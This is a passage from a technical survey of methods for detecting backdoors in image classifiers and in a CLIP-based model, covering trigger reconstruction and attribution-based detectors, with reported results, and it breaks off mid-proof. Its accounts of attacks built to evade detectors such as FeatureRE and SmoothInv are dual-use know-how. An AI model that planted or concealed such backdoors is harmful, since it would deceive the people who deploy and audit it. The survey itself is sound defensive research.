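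According to Reese and colleagues, K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and with ABS, a detector that looks for suspicious neurons by raising their activations. On the official test models, which included triggers left out of the comparison with other methods, K-Arm's AUC was 0.90 or 0.91 in all four rounds, at 200 to 290 seconds per model. K-Arm classifies a TrojAI model as backdoored if the smallest mask is below 300, rather than using an outlier test. This cut-off would need resetting for images of another size. In about 10% of the backdoored models that Shen and colleagues sampled, the target class never ended up with the smallest mask.

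This problem is worse for object detectors, which label many boxes in each picture. Reese and colleagues report that older scanners took about 50 hours on average to check one such model, while the competition allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by running a few steps for all the boxes, continuing only with the most promising ones, and restricting the patch to polygons.

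### Adding assumptions about the trigger's shape

The search can scatter faint specks across the whole picture and still keep the total mask size low, so the result may not look like a sticker. Hu and colleagues therefore added a penalty that favours a single connected patch of any shape. Their method is known as TopoTrigger.

The penalty treats the mask as a landscape whose height at each pixel is the mask value. As a water level falls from the top, each peak appears as an island and later merges with a higher one when the water drops below the pass between them. For every island except the most prominent, the penalty adds the square of the drop from its peak to that pass. If a mask has one peak at 0.9 and another at 0.6, with a pass at 0.2 between them, the penalty is (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16. Gradient descent on this penalty lowers the second peak and raises the pass, so the smaller island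 either sinks or joins the larger one.

TopoTrigger also avoids trying each target class in turn, by searching for a patch that pushes a picture out of its original class into any other. It repeats the search with a reward for differing from earlier results, and Hu and colleagues collect three candidates for each picture. They describe each candidate by features such as its size, its number of pieces and how well it changes the label, and pass these to a second network that decides whether the model has a backdoor.

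This gave AUCs between 0.87 and 0.92 on the four TrojAI rounds. In the fourth round, leaving out the shape penalty lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.89, and keeping only one candidate lowered it to 0.85. Results varied by up to 0.06 between test splits, so the benefit of the shape penalty to the AUC is uncertain. The penalty did shorten the search from about 50 steps to 30. The comparison with Neural Cleanse is uneven because the second network learned from hundreds of models labelled as clean or backdoored, while Neural Cleanse uses no labelled models. With only 25 labelled models, the AUC was 0.77, well above the 0.58 that Hu and colleagues reported for Neural Cleanse on the fourth round.

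### Starting from a universal perturbation

The search's starting point can also affect what it finds. The loss in Neural Cleanse covers both the mask and the pattern, but Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal Soldier* that the search mostly adjusts the mask and barely changes the random initial pattern. It can then settle on a real feature of the class, such as an aeroplane's wings.

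One method instead starts from a universal perturbation aimed at the suspected class, which it builds from about 300 clean pictures. For each picture not yet classified as the suspected class, it finds the smallest extra change that would put the picture in that class and adds that change to a running total. It stops once the total works on about 60% of the pictures. It then splits the result into a mask and a pattern and refines both, penalizing large masks and rewarding similarity between the altered picture and the original. In one network with a backdoor, the final mask size was 4.49 for the backdoor's target class and 53.76 on average for the others.

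According to the tables in Xu and colleagues' paper, their method, Universal Soldier, detected 171 of 175 backdoored networks, and Neural Cleanse detected 148. (The paper's conclusion gives 157 of 160 for Universal Soldier.) Universal Soldier raised no false alarms on 65 clean networks. More than half of the difference in detections came from 15 networks whose trigger changes from picture to picture. Universal Soldier caught all of them, and Neural Cleanse missed them all. Of 100 ordinary patches in small colour pictures, Universal Soldier found 98 and Neural Cleanse found 93.

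Universal Soldier was also faster on a set of larger photographs, taking 267 seconds per model compared with 1,154 for Neural Cleanse. That time excludes building the universal perturbations, on the grounds that similar networks can share them. But a perturbation built on a different network contains no information about the backdoor in the network being tested, so sharing removes much of the reason for starting the search from one.

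### Recovering a trigger from one picture

All these searches need enough clean pictures to rule out changes that work on only one of them. With a single picture, an ordinary search tends to end in adversarial noise. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, get round this by making the network less sensitive to such noise before they search. Their method, SmoothInv, makes 40 copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, and averages the network's outputs:

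G(x) = (1/40)·Σ F(x + δᵢ),

where F gives the network's class probabilities and each δᵢ is random noise. A delicate adversarial pattern has little effect on this average, but a trigger that still works under noise keeps its effect. The gradient of G therefore tends to point towards the trigger. Starting from the clean picture, Sun and Kolter take 400 steps that raise the probability of the target class, while keeping the total change within a fixed size. There is no mask.

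The comparison used four backdoored networks and gave each search one picture and the correct target class. The table shows how often the recovered change then worked on other pictures. "Plain attack" is the same search without the added noise.

| Trigger | True trigger | Neural Cleanse | TopoTrigger | Plain attack | SmoothInv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon (TrojAI) | 100% | 12.2% | 28.4% | 36.0% | 88.0% |
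| Coloured square | 54.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Nine pixels | 99.3% | 0% | 0% | 84.1% | 99.5% |
| One pixel | 79.7% | 0% | 4.4% | 84.9% | 99.5% |

The plain attack did surprisingly well on the two smallest triggers. This fits Mu and colleagues' finding that adversarial attacks on a backdoored network drift towards the backdoor. For the nine-pixel and one-pixel triggers, SmoothInv put its change in the correct corner. For the coloured square, it produced scattered patches in the right colours. These patches worked more often than the attacker's own trigger, so a high success rate doesn't mean the copy is exact.

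Because SmoothInv fixes the size of the change, it can't identify the target class by comparing sizes. Sun and Kolter instead check whether a change found on one picture also works on others. In all four networks, only the change for the true target class worked on other pictures, but this check requires more than one picture. They tested no clean networks, so they couldn't measure a false alarm rate in this experiment, and they left detection to future work.

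They also tried to defeat SmoothInv with two backdoored networks. The first had a trigger made of random noise, which the noise SmoothInv adds might have hidden. SmoothInv still recovered changes that worked 65% of the time, or 91% when larger changes were allowed. The second was trained to ignore its nine-pixel trigger when noise was added. This training lowered the backdoor's own success rate from 99% to 93%, and SmoothInv's changes still worked 89% of the time.

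### Searching without gradients

A company may sell access to a classifier without revealing its weights. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for triggers in this setting, using only a few clean images and the probabilities the model returns.

Counting how many pictures a candidate trigger sends to the target class is a poor guide for such a search, because most small improvements to the trigger don't change any labels. Popovic and colleagues replace the count with a smooth version. For each picture with the candidate trigger, they take the target class's probability and subtract the highest probability among the other classes. They turn the difference d into a number between 0 and 1 using 1/(1 + e^(−λd)), and average the results over all the pictures. Suppose λ is 10, and for one picture the target class has a probability of 0.30 and the leading class 0.60. That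 picture counts for 0.05. If a better trigger changes these probabilities to 0.40 and 0.50, the label stays the same but the picture counts for 0.27.

The search uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random patch and repeatedly makes a small random change to the patch's colours, shape or position. It keeps every change that raises the score. Early on, it also keeps many that lower the score, which helps it move past patches that no small change would improve, but it accepts fewer of these as the run goes on. In theory, the search finds the best possible trigger given enough steps, but no real run is guaranteed to find it.

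DeBackdoor scores a model by the success rate of the best trigger it finds, so it needs no outlier test and can handle several target classes. It still assumes that triggers are small and limits the patch's size, because a large enough patch would succeed on any network. Popovic and colleagues tested it on models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, and it beat all 39 entries. Neural Cleanse did worse, which they attribute to the target class's patch often being not much smaller than the others in these models. For patches, DeBackdoor's AUC was 1.0 on small colour pictures and traffic signs but 0.9 on handwritten digits, where some triggers measured 10 by 10 pixels in a picture of 28 by 28. A patch that large can redraw the digit, and whenever DeBackdoor identified the wrong target class, it chose 8, which is easy to make from other digits.

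Even with a perfect AUC, the defender must choose a cut-off. Popovic and colleagues normally flag a model if the smooth success rate exceeds 95%. For one attack that hides faint noise in each picture, the average rate was 75% for backdoored networks trained on small colour pictures and 16% for clean ones. The AUC was perfect, but the usual cut-off would have missed some of the backdoors. The defender must also tell the search what kind of trigger to look for, such as a patch, a blend or a warp. FeatureRE and UNICORN, two earlier methods that do use gradients, try to cover several kinds with one search.

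## How are triggers found when they are not small patches?

A pixel mask can only describe a trigger that puts the same pattern in the same place on every picture. This suits a sticker, but not a warp, which moves pixels so that the change depends on what the picture shows, or a colour filter, which alters every pixel by an amount that depends on its original colour. A mask can describe a blended image exactly, but only by spreading over the whole picture. With λ = 0.2 on a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the mask has a size of about 205, compared with 16 for an opaque patch of 4 by 4, so a search for an unusually small mask can easily miss it.

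### What the altered pictures share inside the network

Triggers that are not small patches can still produce similar activations inside the network across different pictures. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) compared six backdoored networks, each with a different kind of trigger. The researchers used SHAP to pick out the 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer that mattered most to the backdoor. The overall activation of these neurons was similar for most pictures with the trigger, whatever else the pictures showed. Points that agree in some coordinates and vary freely in the others lie on a flat surface, which the researchers call a hyperplane.

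Their detector, FeatureRE, searches for this surface. It splits the network into a part A, which turns a picture into features, and a part B, which turns the features into class scores. For a suspected target class t, it minimises

ℓ(t, B((1 − m)·A(x) + m·v)),

where m is now a mask over features and v holds the values to put there. This is the patch formula from Neural Cleanse moved inside the network. But features have no fixed range as pixels do, so a search over features alone could end at values that no picture produces. FeatureRE therefore also trains a second network, F, to alter the pictures themselves, and sets v to the average masked features of the altered pictures. F may change each picture only slightly, the masked features must be nearly the same for all the altered pictures, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the features. FeatureRE flags the model if the result sends more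 than 80% of pictures to class t.

With ten clean pictures per class, FeatureRE detected 18 of 20 networks with a filter trigger, 18 of 20 with a warp and 19 of 20 with input-specific patterns. K-Arm, which searches for small masks, detected none, nine and two, respectively. FeatureRE is weaker against an attacker who knows how it works. When Wang, Mei and colleagues trained patch backdoors whose features overlapped with ordinary ones, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, but the networks' accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%.

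### Learning a space in which the trigger is simple

A filter changes every pixel, but it might change only one number in a description of the picture that lists its overall tone separately. The same group's next detector looks for such a description. In *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), the altered picture is

x′ = Q((1 − m)·P(x) + m·v),

where the network P translates the picture into a new space and the network Q translates it back. If P and Q left their inputs unchanged, this would be the ordinary patch formula. The search trains both networks along with the mask and pattern. It requires Q(P(x)) to be close to x, limits the mask to about 10% of the new space, and keeps the altered picture similar to the original.

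These conditions would still allow changes that have nothing to do with a backdoor. UNICORN therefore combines a small share of the internal features from a picture with the candidate trigger and the rest from a different clean picture, and requires the network to choose the target class for the combination. This assumes that a backdoor overrides whatever else the network detects. In one patch-backdoored network, combining the features tied to the real trigger with the remaining features of random clean pictures still produced the target label 95% of the time. Dropping the requirement lowered the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers from 94% to 65% on one network design.

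The table shows how many of 20 backdoored networks each method detected for each trigger, and how many of 20 clean networks it wrongly flagged.

| Method | Patch | Filter | Warp | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| TopoTrigger | 18 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| UNICORN | 19 | 20 | 18 | 1 |

The learned space seems to account for most of the improvement on filters, since adding only the feature requirement to Neural Cleanse raised its accuracy on them from 52.5% to 55%. UNICORN takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse and needs a new P and Q for each suspected class. If the backdoor works on only one source class, UNICORN may need a new P and Q for every pair of classes.

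### Making separate changes agree

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, raise this objection about pairs and propose a method, CEPA, that needs no extra networks. CEPA gives each picture x its own change δₓ, so it doesn't have to assume how the trigger enters the picture. Instead, it requires the changes to have the same effect on the features f(x) in some internal layer. For a suspected class t, it minimises the average over the clean pictures of

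−log pₜ(x + δₓ) + λ‖f(x + δₓ) − f(x) − μ‖²,

where pₜ is the probability of class t and μ is the average shift in the features. The search alternates between improving the individual changes and recalculating μ.

If t is a backdoor's target, the changes should shift the features in similar ways, and μ should be large. Otherwise, the changes should amount to ordinary adversarial perturbations, each moving its picture across the boundary in a different way, so the feature shifts should largely cancel out in μ. CEPA therefore compares the classes by the size of μ and by the spread of the shifts relative to that size.

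Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network for each of four triggers: a patch, a warp, a faint chessboard and a blended picture. Based on the size of μ in the fifth layer, the anomaly indices of the target classes were 27.5, 7.1, 7.5 and 7.3, respectively, while the highest index in a clean network was 0.5. Similarity between the changes in pixels was not a useful sign of the patch or the chessboard. For these two triggers, the changes agreed much more clearly inside the network than in pixels.

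The choice of layer matters, because the chessboard's index was only 0.2 in layer 13. Li and colleagues suggest checking several layers and raising an alarm if any index reaches 2. That rule would also have flagged the clean network, because the relative spread of its shifts had an index of 2.02 in layer 13. CEPA took about two hours to examine a network that takes 20 minutes to train.

### Backdoors with weak internal features

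Searching a network's internal features for triggers can miss simple patches that a pixel search finds. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *BAN* that FeatureRE, which searches features, flagged only 14 of 20 networks of one architecture that had patch backdoors, while Neural Cleanse, which searches pixels, flagged all 20. They found that the patch's features differed less from ordinary features than the features of more elaborate triggers did.

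The feature mask used by an earlier detector, BTI-DBF, can be misleading. BTI-DBF looks for a mask that keeps features that give the correct label and leaves out features that give a wrong one. The objective doesn't penalize the mask's size, so for a patch-backdoored network the mask grew to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. The remaining features gave wrong labels mainly because so few were left. BTI-DBF caught only five of 20 such networks, but it caught 18 after Xu and colleagues added a size penalty.

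Their own method, BAN, also tests the network's weights by multiplying them by factors close to 1, chosen to cause as many errors on clean pictures as possible. In a clean network the errors spread over the classes, but in a backdoored network they tend to collect in the target class. This resembles the drift that Mu and colleagues saw when they attacked the pictures instead of the weights. The result varies between runs, so BAN combines this neuron noise with a size-penalised mask. After disturbing the weights, it gives the final layer only the features that the mask assigned to the backdoor. This has little effect on a clean network's accuracy but greatly lowers that of a backdoored one.

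Xu and colleagues tested 300 backdoored and 60 clean CIFAR-10 networks, covering three designs and five kinds of trigger. BAN classified 350 of the 360 correctly and raised no false alarms. UNICORN wrongly flagged 20 of the clean networks, and FeatureRE wrongly flagged ten. BAN was also faster, taking 56 seconds on one design where FeatureRE took 298. But BAN does not reconstruct the trigger, so a person checking an alarm has no image of it to inspect.

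### Generating a trigger with a diffusion model

In *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025), the search for a trigger needs no clean pictures. It uses a diffusion model, a network that produces a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. A classifier can guide the process, because its gradient shows how to change the unfinished picture to make a chosen class more likely. DISTIL uses the suspect classifier as the guide. For a source class s and a target class t, it shifts the average result of each step by

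Σ·∇ log[fₜ(x) / fₛ(x)] + λ₁·η,

where Σ is the variance that the diffusion model uses at that step, and fₜ and fₛ are the classifier's outputs for the two classes. The gradient favours patterns that the classifier takes for class t and not for class s. The last term adds fresh random noise η, with each value between 0 and 1. After 50 steps, DISTIL keeps the picture as a candidate trigger if the classifier gives class t a high enough probability, for instance 95%. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.

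Both the diffusion model and the added noise help keep the search away from adversarial perturbations. The diffusion model was trained on real pictures, so it is unlikely to produce the fine, irregular patterns that a direct search over pixels often finds. DISTIL generates only the trigger and then places it on other pictures, so the combined picture, such as a stop sign with a yellow square on it, does not have to look realistic. The noise η, like the noise in SmoothInv, should break up delicate adversarial patterns but not real triggers.

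Mirzaei and colleagues measured what each part of the method contributes on six rounds of TrojAI models. The diffusion model contributed much more than the added noise. The full method classified about 81% of the models correctly on average. Accuracy fell to 79% without the noise, and to 66% when a direct search over pixels replaced the diffusion model, even though that version also used clean pictures.

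To decide whether a network has a backdoor, DISTIL adds each candidate trigger to held-out pictures from the source class and averages the probability of the target class minus the probability of the source class. The network's score is the highest average for any pair of classes. Clean networks also have patterns they associate with a class, but Mirzaei and colleagues expect these to transfer less well to other pictures. This step needs clean pictures, so "data-free" in the paper's title applies only to the reconstruction.

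On BackdoorBench, a collection of models with many kinds of backdoor, DISTIL's average accuracy was 88.5%, 7.1 percentage points higher than the next best method, BTI-DBF. The lead was larger for input-specific triggers on CIFAR-10 (93.2% against 79.2%). However, BTI-DBF was slightly better than DISTIL for warping triggers on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. K-Arm did better than DISTIL in three of the six TrojAI rounds, where most triggers were patches.

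For object detectors, DISTIL adds a second gradient that pulls the predicted boxes towards a corner of the image, and its score includes how far the boxes move. It classified 63.7% of these models correctly, 9.4 percentage points more than TopoTrigger, the next best method.

Some of DISTIL's accuracy depends on having example models. Mirzaei and colleagues chose its settings using TrojAI's training models, and with fixed settings its average accuracy over the six rounds fell from 81% to 76%. Trying every pair of classes is also slow. A faster version pairs each target class only with the source class whose average features are least like the target's. It averaged 77%, although Mirzaei and colleagues describe the shortcut as not reducing accuracy.

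### Searching with unrelated pictures

CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, classifies a picture by finding the class description whose internal representation is most similar to the picture's. A company can pay a provider to adapt CLIP to its own classes by training a small extra network that adjusts the descriptions for each picture. A dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in this network. The trigger strongly shifts the descriptions but barely affects CLIP's representation of the picture, so detectors that look for unusual picture features have little to find.

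Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, search for these triggers using 1,000 unlabelled pictures that show none of the candidate classes. Unrelated pictures are enough because the backdoor sends those to the target class too, so the company doesn't have to share its own data with whoever checks the model. For each class c, the search looks for a single change δ that minimises the average of

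−[s_c(x + δ) − max s_k(x + δ)],

where s_c is the picture's similarity to the description of class c and the maximum is over all other classes k. No pixel may change by more than 4/255 of its range, but all of them may change.

This margin loss compares the target only with its strongest rival. Raising s_c alone could leave the label unchanged if a rival's similarity also rose. On one faint trigger that covers the whole image, the changes found with the margin loss worked 91% of the time, compared with 81% for cross-entropy and 78% for raising s_c alone.

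CLIP-Inspector looks for a class whose change has an unusually high success rate and an unusually low loss. Jindal and colleagues tested it on 10 clean and 40 backdoored models, including some with blended and warping triggers. It classified 47 of the 50 correctly, with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse on the same models. Scanning 50 classes took less than an hour, while Neural Cleanse took six hours.

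The three mistakes were a false alarm on a model for aircraft types and two missed backdoors, one in a texture model and one in a satellite image model. Jindal and colleagues suggest that backdoors stand out less when the classes are hard to tell apart. When the method used 100 pictures instead of 1,000, the success rate of the reconstructed triggers fell by 50 to 60%.

CLIP-Inspector also tested backdoors trained to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore close copies. It could still detect these reliably, and the attack's success rate fell by 30 to 40% on average. The paper did not test triggers that are natural features of a scene.

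### Triggers that are natural features

A semantic backdoor uses a natural feature as its trigger, such as when a network labels green cars as frogs. Triggered pictures have no patch or filter that distinguishes them from clean ones, and the defender's small set of clean pictures may contain no green cars.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, compare how the network's neurons contribute to different classes. Their method, SODA, takes each neuron x in the last dense layer before the output and measures its effect on the score y_c of every class c:

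|E[y_c] − E[y_c | do(x = x + 1)]|,

where E is the average over clean pictures and "do" means setting the neuron's activation to the new value while the picture stays the same. SODA adds 1, instead of only scaling the activation, because a neuron that responds to green cars may be silent on all the clean pictures.

SODA produces a list of neuron effects for each class. It calculates the correlation between each class's list and the average list for the other classes, and flags a class with an unusually low correlation as the target. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this on a network they had trained to label an 8 on a blue background as a 3. The correlation was 0.45 for the digit 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other nine digits. Under the median test from Neural Cleanse, the digit 3 had an anomaly index of 4.4, and no other digit exceeded 1.6.

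SODA looks for the source class by checking which class's clean pictures score highest for the target. The 8s, which look somewhat like 3s, had the highest average score at 1.67, followed by the 5s at 1.08. This evidence is weaker, because the same median test gives the 8s an index of only 1.6, below the usual cut-off of 2. Two classes can also look alike without a backdoor, so if SODA finds several possible source classes, it drops those for which the target's own pictures also score high. Sun and colleagues report that SODA distinguished all 14 of their backdoored networks from seven clean ones.

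In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) object to SODA because no single class would stand out if an attacker put a backdoor in every class. They compare whole models instead. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer and asks a company to train a classifier. The authority supplies the training data and knows the training procedure, so it can train its own clean models, which differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. It also trains models with semantic backdoors by adding unrelated pictures to one class. The whole pool contains fewer than 30 models.

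The suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models, where distance measures how differently two models respond to the same inputs. The authority sets the cut-off that best separates its own clean and poisoned models. Ordinary test pictures may never activate the backdoor, so the method that Berta and colleagues found most reliable generates new inputs from the suspect model. The search favours inputs that the model assigns to a class even though they are far from that class's clean examples. If the company secretly trained the model to put unrelated pictures in a class, the generated inputs are more likely to resemble those pictures, and the clean models should respond to them differently.

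The comparison worked best when the authority also asked the company to train the model on adversarial examples. With both measures, it often separated clean and poisoned models completely. Someone who downloads a finished model without its training data can't use this method, because they can't train clean models for comparison.

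## Can an explanation of one decision locate the trigger in the input?

When a picture already contains the trigger, the defender only has to find it, and an attribution map may show where it is. But the defender can't use the map alone to distinguish a trigger, such as a Post-it on a traffic sign, from a real feature of the sign, because either can lead to a label. Most detectors of this kind therefore use the map only to choose a region, then test that region by altering pictures and running the classifier again.

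### How Grad-CAM draws its map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer, because its neurons respond to recognisable parts of objects and still record where in the picture those parts are. The layer's output is a stack of small grids, called feature maps, and each grid Aₖ shows where the network found feature k. For a class with score y, taken before the network turns scores into probabilities, Grad-CAM computes

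αₖ = (1/Z)·Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

M(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ·Aₖ(i, j)),

where Z is the number of cells in the grid. The weight αₖ is the average effect of feature k on the score, and M is the heat map.

For the stop sign with the Post-it and the class "speed limit", suppose one feature has a value of 3 over the Post-it and a weight of 0.5, and another has a value of 4 over the word "STOP" and a weight of −0.4. The weighted sum is 1.5 over the Post-it and −1.6 over the word. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the 1.5 and changes the −1.6 to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this last step, the map sometimes covers more than the class in question and locates objects less well.

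The map takes little compute, only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. It is coarse because a typical grid has only 14 by 14 cells. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the area highlighted for a small trigger also includes some of its surroundings.

### Pasting the region onto other pictures

A trigger should still work when pasted onto another image, while a piece of an ordinary object usually should not. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses this difference to look for any small, reusable patch, so it covers both backdoor triggers and adversarial patches.

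SentiNet first draws the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keeps every area above 15% of the map's maximum. This region can include real objects as well as the trigger, and in one face picture it covered both the trigger and the face. SentiNet therefore cuts the picture into segments, classifies each one, and picks the two classes with the highest confidence other than the predicted class. It draws a map for each of these two classes and subtracts it from the first map, leaving the areas that matter only to the predicted class.

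Next, SentiNet pastes the region onto 100 clean pictures and counts how many the network now assigns to the predicted class. A large region could change labels just by covering the objects in those pictures. To check for this, SentiNet fills the same region with random noise and records the network's average confidence. If the original region changes 95 labels and confidence stays high with the noise, the region's content must be responsible. If confidence is low with the noise, the original region may have changed the labels just by covering objects.

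The last step uses the two numbers to detect attacks, without needing examples of them. Chou and colleagues plot the numbers for clean pictures and fit a curve along the outer edge of the points. They flag a new picture if its point lies beyond the curve by more than a margin, which they set using the clean pictures whose points fall outside the curve.

The table counts only attacks that fooled the network.

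| Attack | Attacks detected | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in a backdoored face-recognition network | 365 of 368 | 0.3% |
| Flower on stop signs, backdoored sign detector | 114 of 134 | 13.1% |
| Adversarial patch, clean ImageNet network | 333 of 338 | 4.8% |
| Printed adversarial patch on video, same network | 93.7% of 541 frames | 9.8% |

The sign detector came from Gu and colleagues. Chou and colleagues attribute the weak result to the detector's coarser map, which has 12 by 12 cells, compared with 16 by 16 for the face network. Its regions probably included parts of the sign unrelated to the trigger.

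The video test of SentiNet used footage of a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. The unprotected network classified every clean frame correctly and every frame with the patch incorrectly. SentiNet made errors on single frames, but a majority vote over ten frames gave the right result for both kinds of video.

Like a patch search that uses pictures from every class, SentiNet should have trouble with a backdoor that works on only one source class.

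### Removing the region and repainting it

A self-driving car can't simply reject a picture of a stop sign. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) therefore tries to repair every picture, whether or not it carries a trigger. It cuts out the part where the Grad-CAM map exceeds a threshold, fills the hole with a plausible background, and passes the result to the classifier.

The threshold determines how much of a picture Februus removes. Doan and colleagues set it once per task, choosing the largest region they can remove and repaint while losing less than 2% accuracy on held-out pictures. Leaving the region blank would reduce accuracy by up to 10%. They fill the region using a generative adversarial network, in which one network paints the missing area while others, called discriminators, are trained to distinguish painted pictures from real ones. One discriminator receives the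 whole picture, and another receives only the painted area. The training pictures need no labels.

The repair was tested on four backdoored networks, which classified small colour pictures, faces, German traffic signs and Belgian traffic signs. It cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 0% and 0.25%, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by at most 1.7 percentage points. It took between 6 and 30 milliseconds. Doan and colleagues report that SentiNet took 23.3 seconds on the slowest of these tasks, although Chou and colleagues had estimated about 2.5 seconds per picture.

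Februus did less well against a face-recognition backdoor that worked on only some source classes. The attack's success rate fell from 97.95% to 15.24%, and removing more of each picture would have lowered both this rate and the classifier's accuracy. Large triggers can also make the repaired pictures harder to recognise. When a Post-it covered a quarter of a traffic sign picture, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time after the repair, but the classifier recognised just 80.61% of the repainted signs.

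The region SentiNet takes from the map has to contain enough of the trigger to work on other pictures, while Februus's region has to contain so much of it that the remainder doesn't work. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested the second requirement on 36 backdoored ImageNet networks. They drew a box around the area that each of seven explanation methods highlighted, replaced its contents with the original clean pixels, and checked whether the network then gave the correct label. Because they used the original pixels, any failure was due to the location of the box, not poor repainting.

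With a trigger of 40 by 40 pixels in the corner, Grad-CAM's box covered the whole trigger in one network design (ResNet-50) and restored the correct label every time. In another (VGG-16), the box covered only a small part of the trigger's interior and restored the correct label only 13% of the time. LIME was the most reliable of the seven methods overall, and Lin and colleagues credit it alone with uncovering whole triggers. Still, on the 18 networks with a single target class, its boxes overlapped the true trigger by only 0.31 to 0.57 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

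In some pictures, a few leftover trigger pixels were enough to cause the wrong label. Lin and colleagues therefore doubt that maps are precise enough for methods like Februus. Februus's results are much better than theirs, perhaps partly because Februus removes as large a region as accuracy allows.

### Attributions at inner layers

A colour filter changes the whole image, so no cut-out region can isolate it. Like the detectors that look for shared features inside a network, *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) can use more than the pixels. It calculates attributions for the image and then, if necessary, for the outputs of successive inner layers.

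They define attributions using integrated gradients, which compares an input x with a neutral baseline b, such as a black picture. The attribution of feature i for the predicted class is

(xᵢ − bᵢ)·∫₀¹ ∂F(b + a·(x − b))/∂xᵢ da,

where F is the class's score. As a goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline to the picture, and the integral averages the gradient along the way. In the experiments, they used DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP.

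At each layer, MISA checks whether the attributions look unusual, using a one-class support vector machine that has learned a boundary around attributions from clean pictures. If the new attributions fall outside this boundary, MISA extracts a candidate trigger by keeping the features whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the mean. It inserts the values of these features into the same layer for 100 clean pictures from other classes. If at least half of these pictures switch to the suspicious label, MISA raises an alarm. Otherwise it moves on to the next layer.

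Kiourti and colleagues trained 409 backdoored networks on digits, clothing, small colour pictures and traffic signs. The table shows the share of triggered pictures that MISA detected from the input layer and from inner layers.

| Trigger | Input layer | Inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 pixels | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| 8 by 8 pixels | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Patch in the centre | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| Spread-out pixels | 67.8% | 97.6% |
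| Colour filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Smooth pattern over the whole picture | 0% | 98.8% |

Input-layer attributions approximated large, central and spread-out triggers poorly. A central trigger is harder to isolate because the object is usually in the center, so clean pictures also have high attributions there. Kiourti and colleagues raise the same objection to SentiNet and Februus. When they replaced DeepSHAP with Grad-CAM on one traffic-sign network with a square trigger, the detection rate fell from 100% to 70.7%. The Grad-CAM version also skipped the anomaly check, but that check can only remove alarms, so skipping it doesn't explain the drop.

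Using inner layers instead of the input layer also raised MISA's false alarm rate on clean networks from 2.8% to 14.7% of pictures. At the 14.7% rate, if only one picture in 1,000 carries a trigger, more than 99% of MISA's alarms would be false, despite its overall AUC of 0.96.

Most of MISA's accuracy comes from inserting the candidate trigger into other pictures, not from the anomaly check. With the settings that Kiourti and colleagues chose, the check alone flagged about 70% of clean pictures. On 23 traffic-sign networks, removing the check raised the false positive rate only from 12.7% to 19.1% and let MISA catch slightly more triggered pictures. The choice of layer also matters, since using one layer near the output detected almost none of the triggers.

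### Which neurons would switch the decision?

A defender can also compute attributions for a class the network didn't predict. For example, given a clean picture of a stop sign that the network labels correctly, the defender can find which neurons contribute most to the score for "speed limit". *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) computes these attributions for every class to find out whether a whole model has a backdoor, using only a few clean, labelled pictures.

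Their method depends on "ghost neurons", which respond both to the trigger and to ordinary features of the target class. In a backdoored network they examined, the neurons that mattered most for the target class on triggered pictures also had high attributions for that class on clean ones. A defender who has never seen the trigger can therefore find these neurons.

For each class, Sikka and colleagues rank the neurons in the second-to-last layer by their average attribution over the clean pictures. They then excite the neurons in that order, a few at a time, by setting their activations to twice the highest activation in the layer. After each step, they measure accuracy on the clean pictures. If a few of the top neurons encode a trigger, exciting them should activate the backdoor and make accuracy collapse. In a clean network, accuracy should fall more gradually. SODA, the semantic backdoor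 detector, also raises activations, but it tests one neuron at a time and compares class scores.

This produces one accuracy curve per class. A second network, trained on models labelled as clean or backdoored, uses the curves to predict whether the model has a backdoor. It extracts the same features from each curve and keeps the maximum of each feature over all classes, so neither the number of classes nor their order matters.

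A theorem is meant to explain why the trigger should occupy only a few neurons. It considers a network with two classes, c = 1 and c = −1, trained so that the trigger still works after small disturbances. Let zᵢ be the features in the second-to-last layer, wᵢ their weights in the final score, and δ the size of the worst disturbance to a feature. For a group of features, define the strength

γ = c·Σwᵢzᵢ / Σ|wᵢ|,

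with both sums over the group. The theorem's proof shows that an average training step changes the size of the group's weights by at most

E[g′·(γ − δ)],

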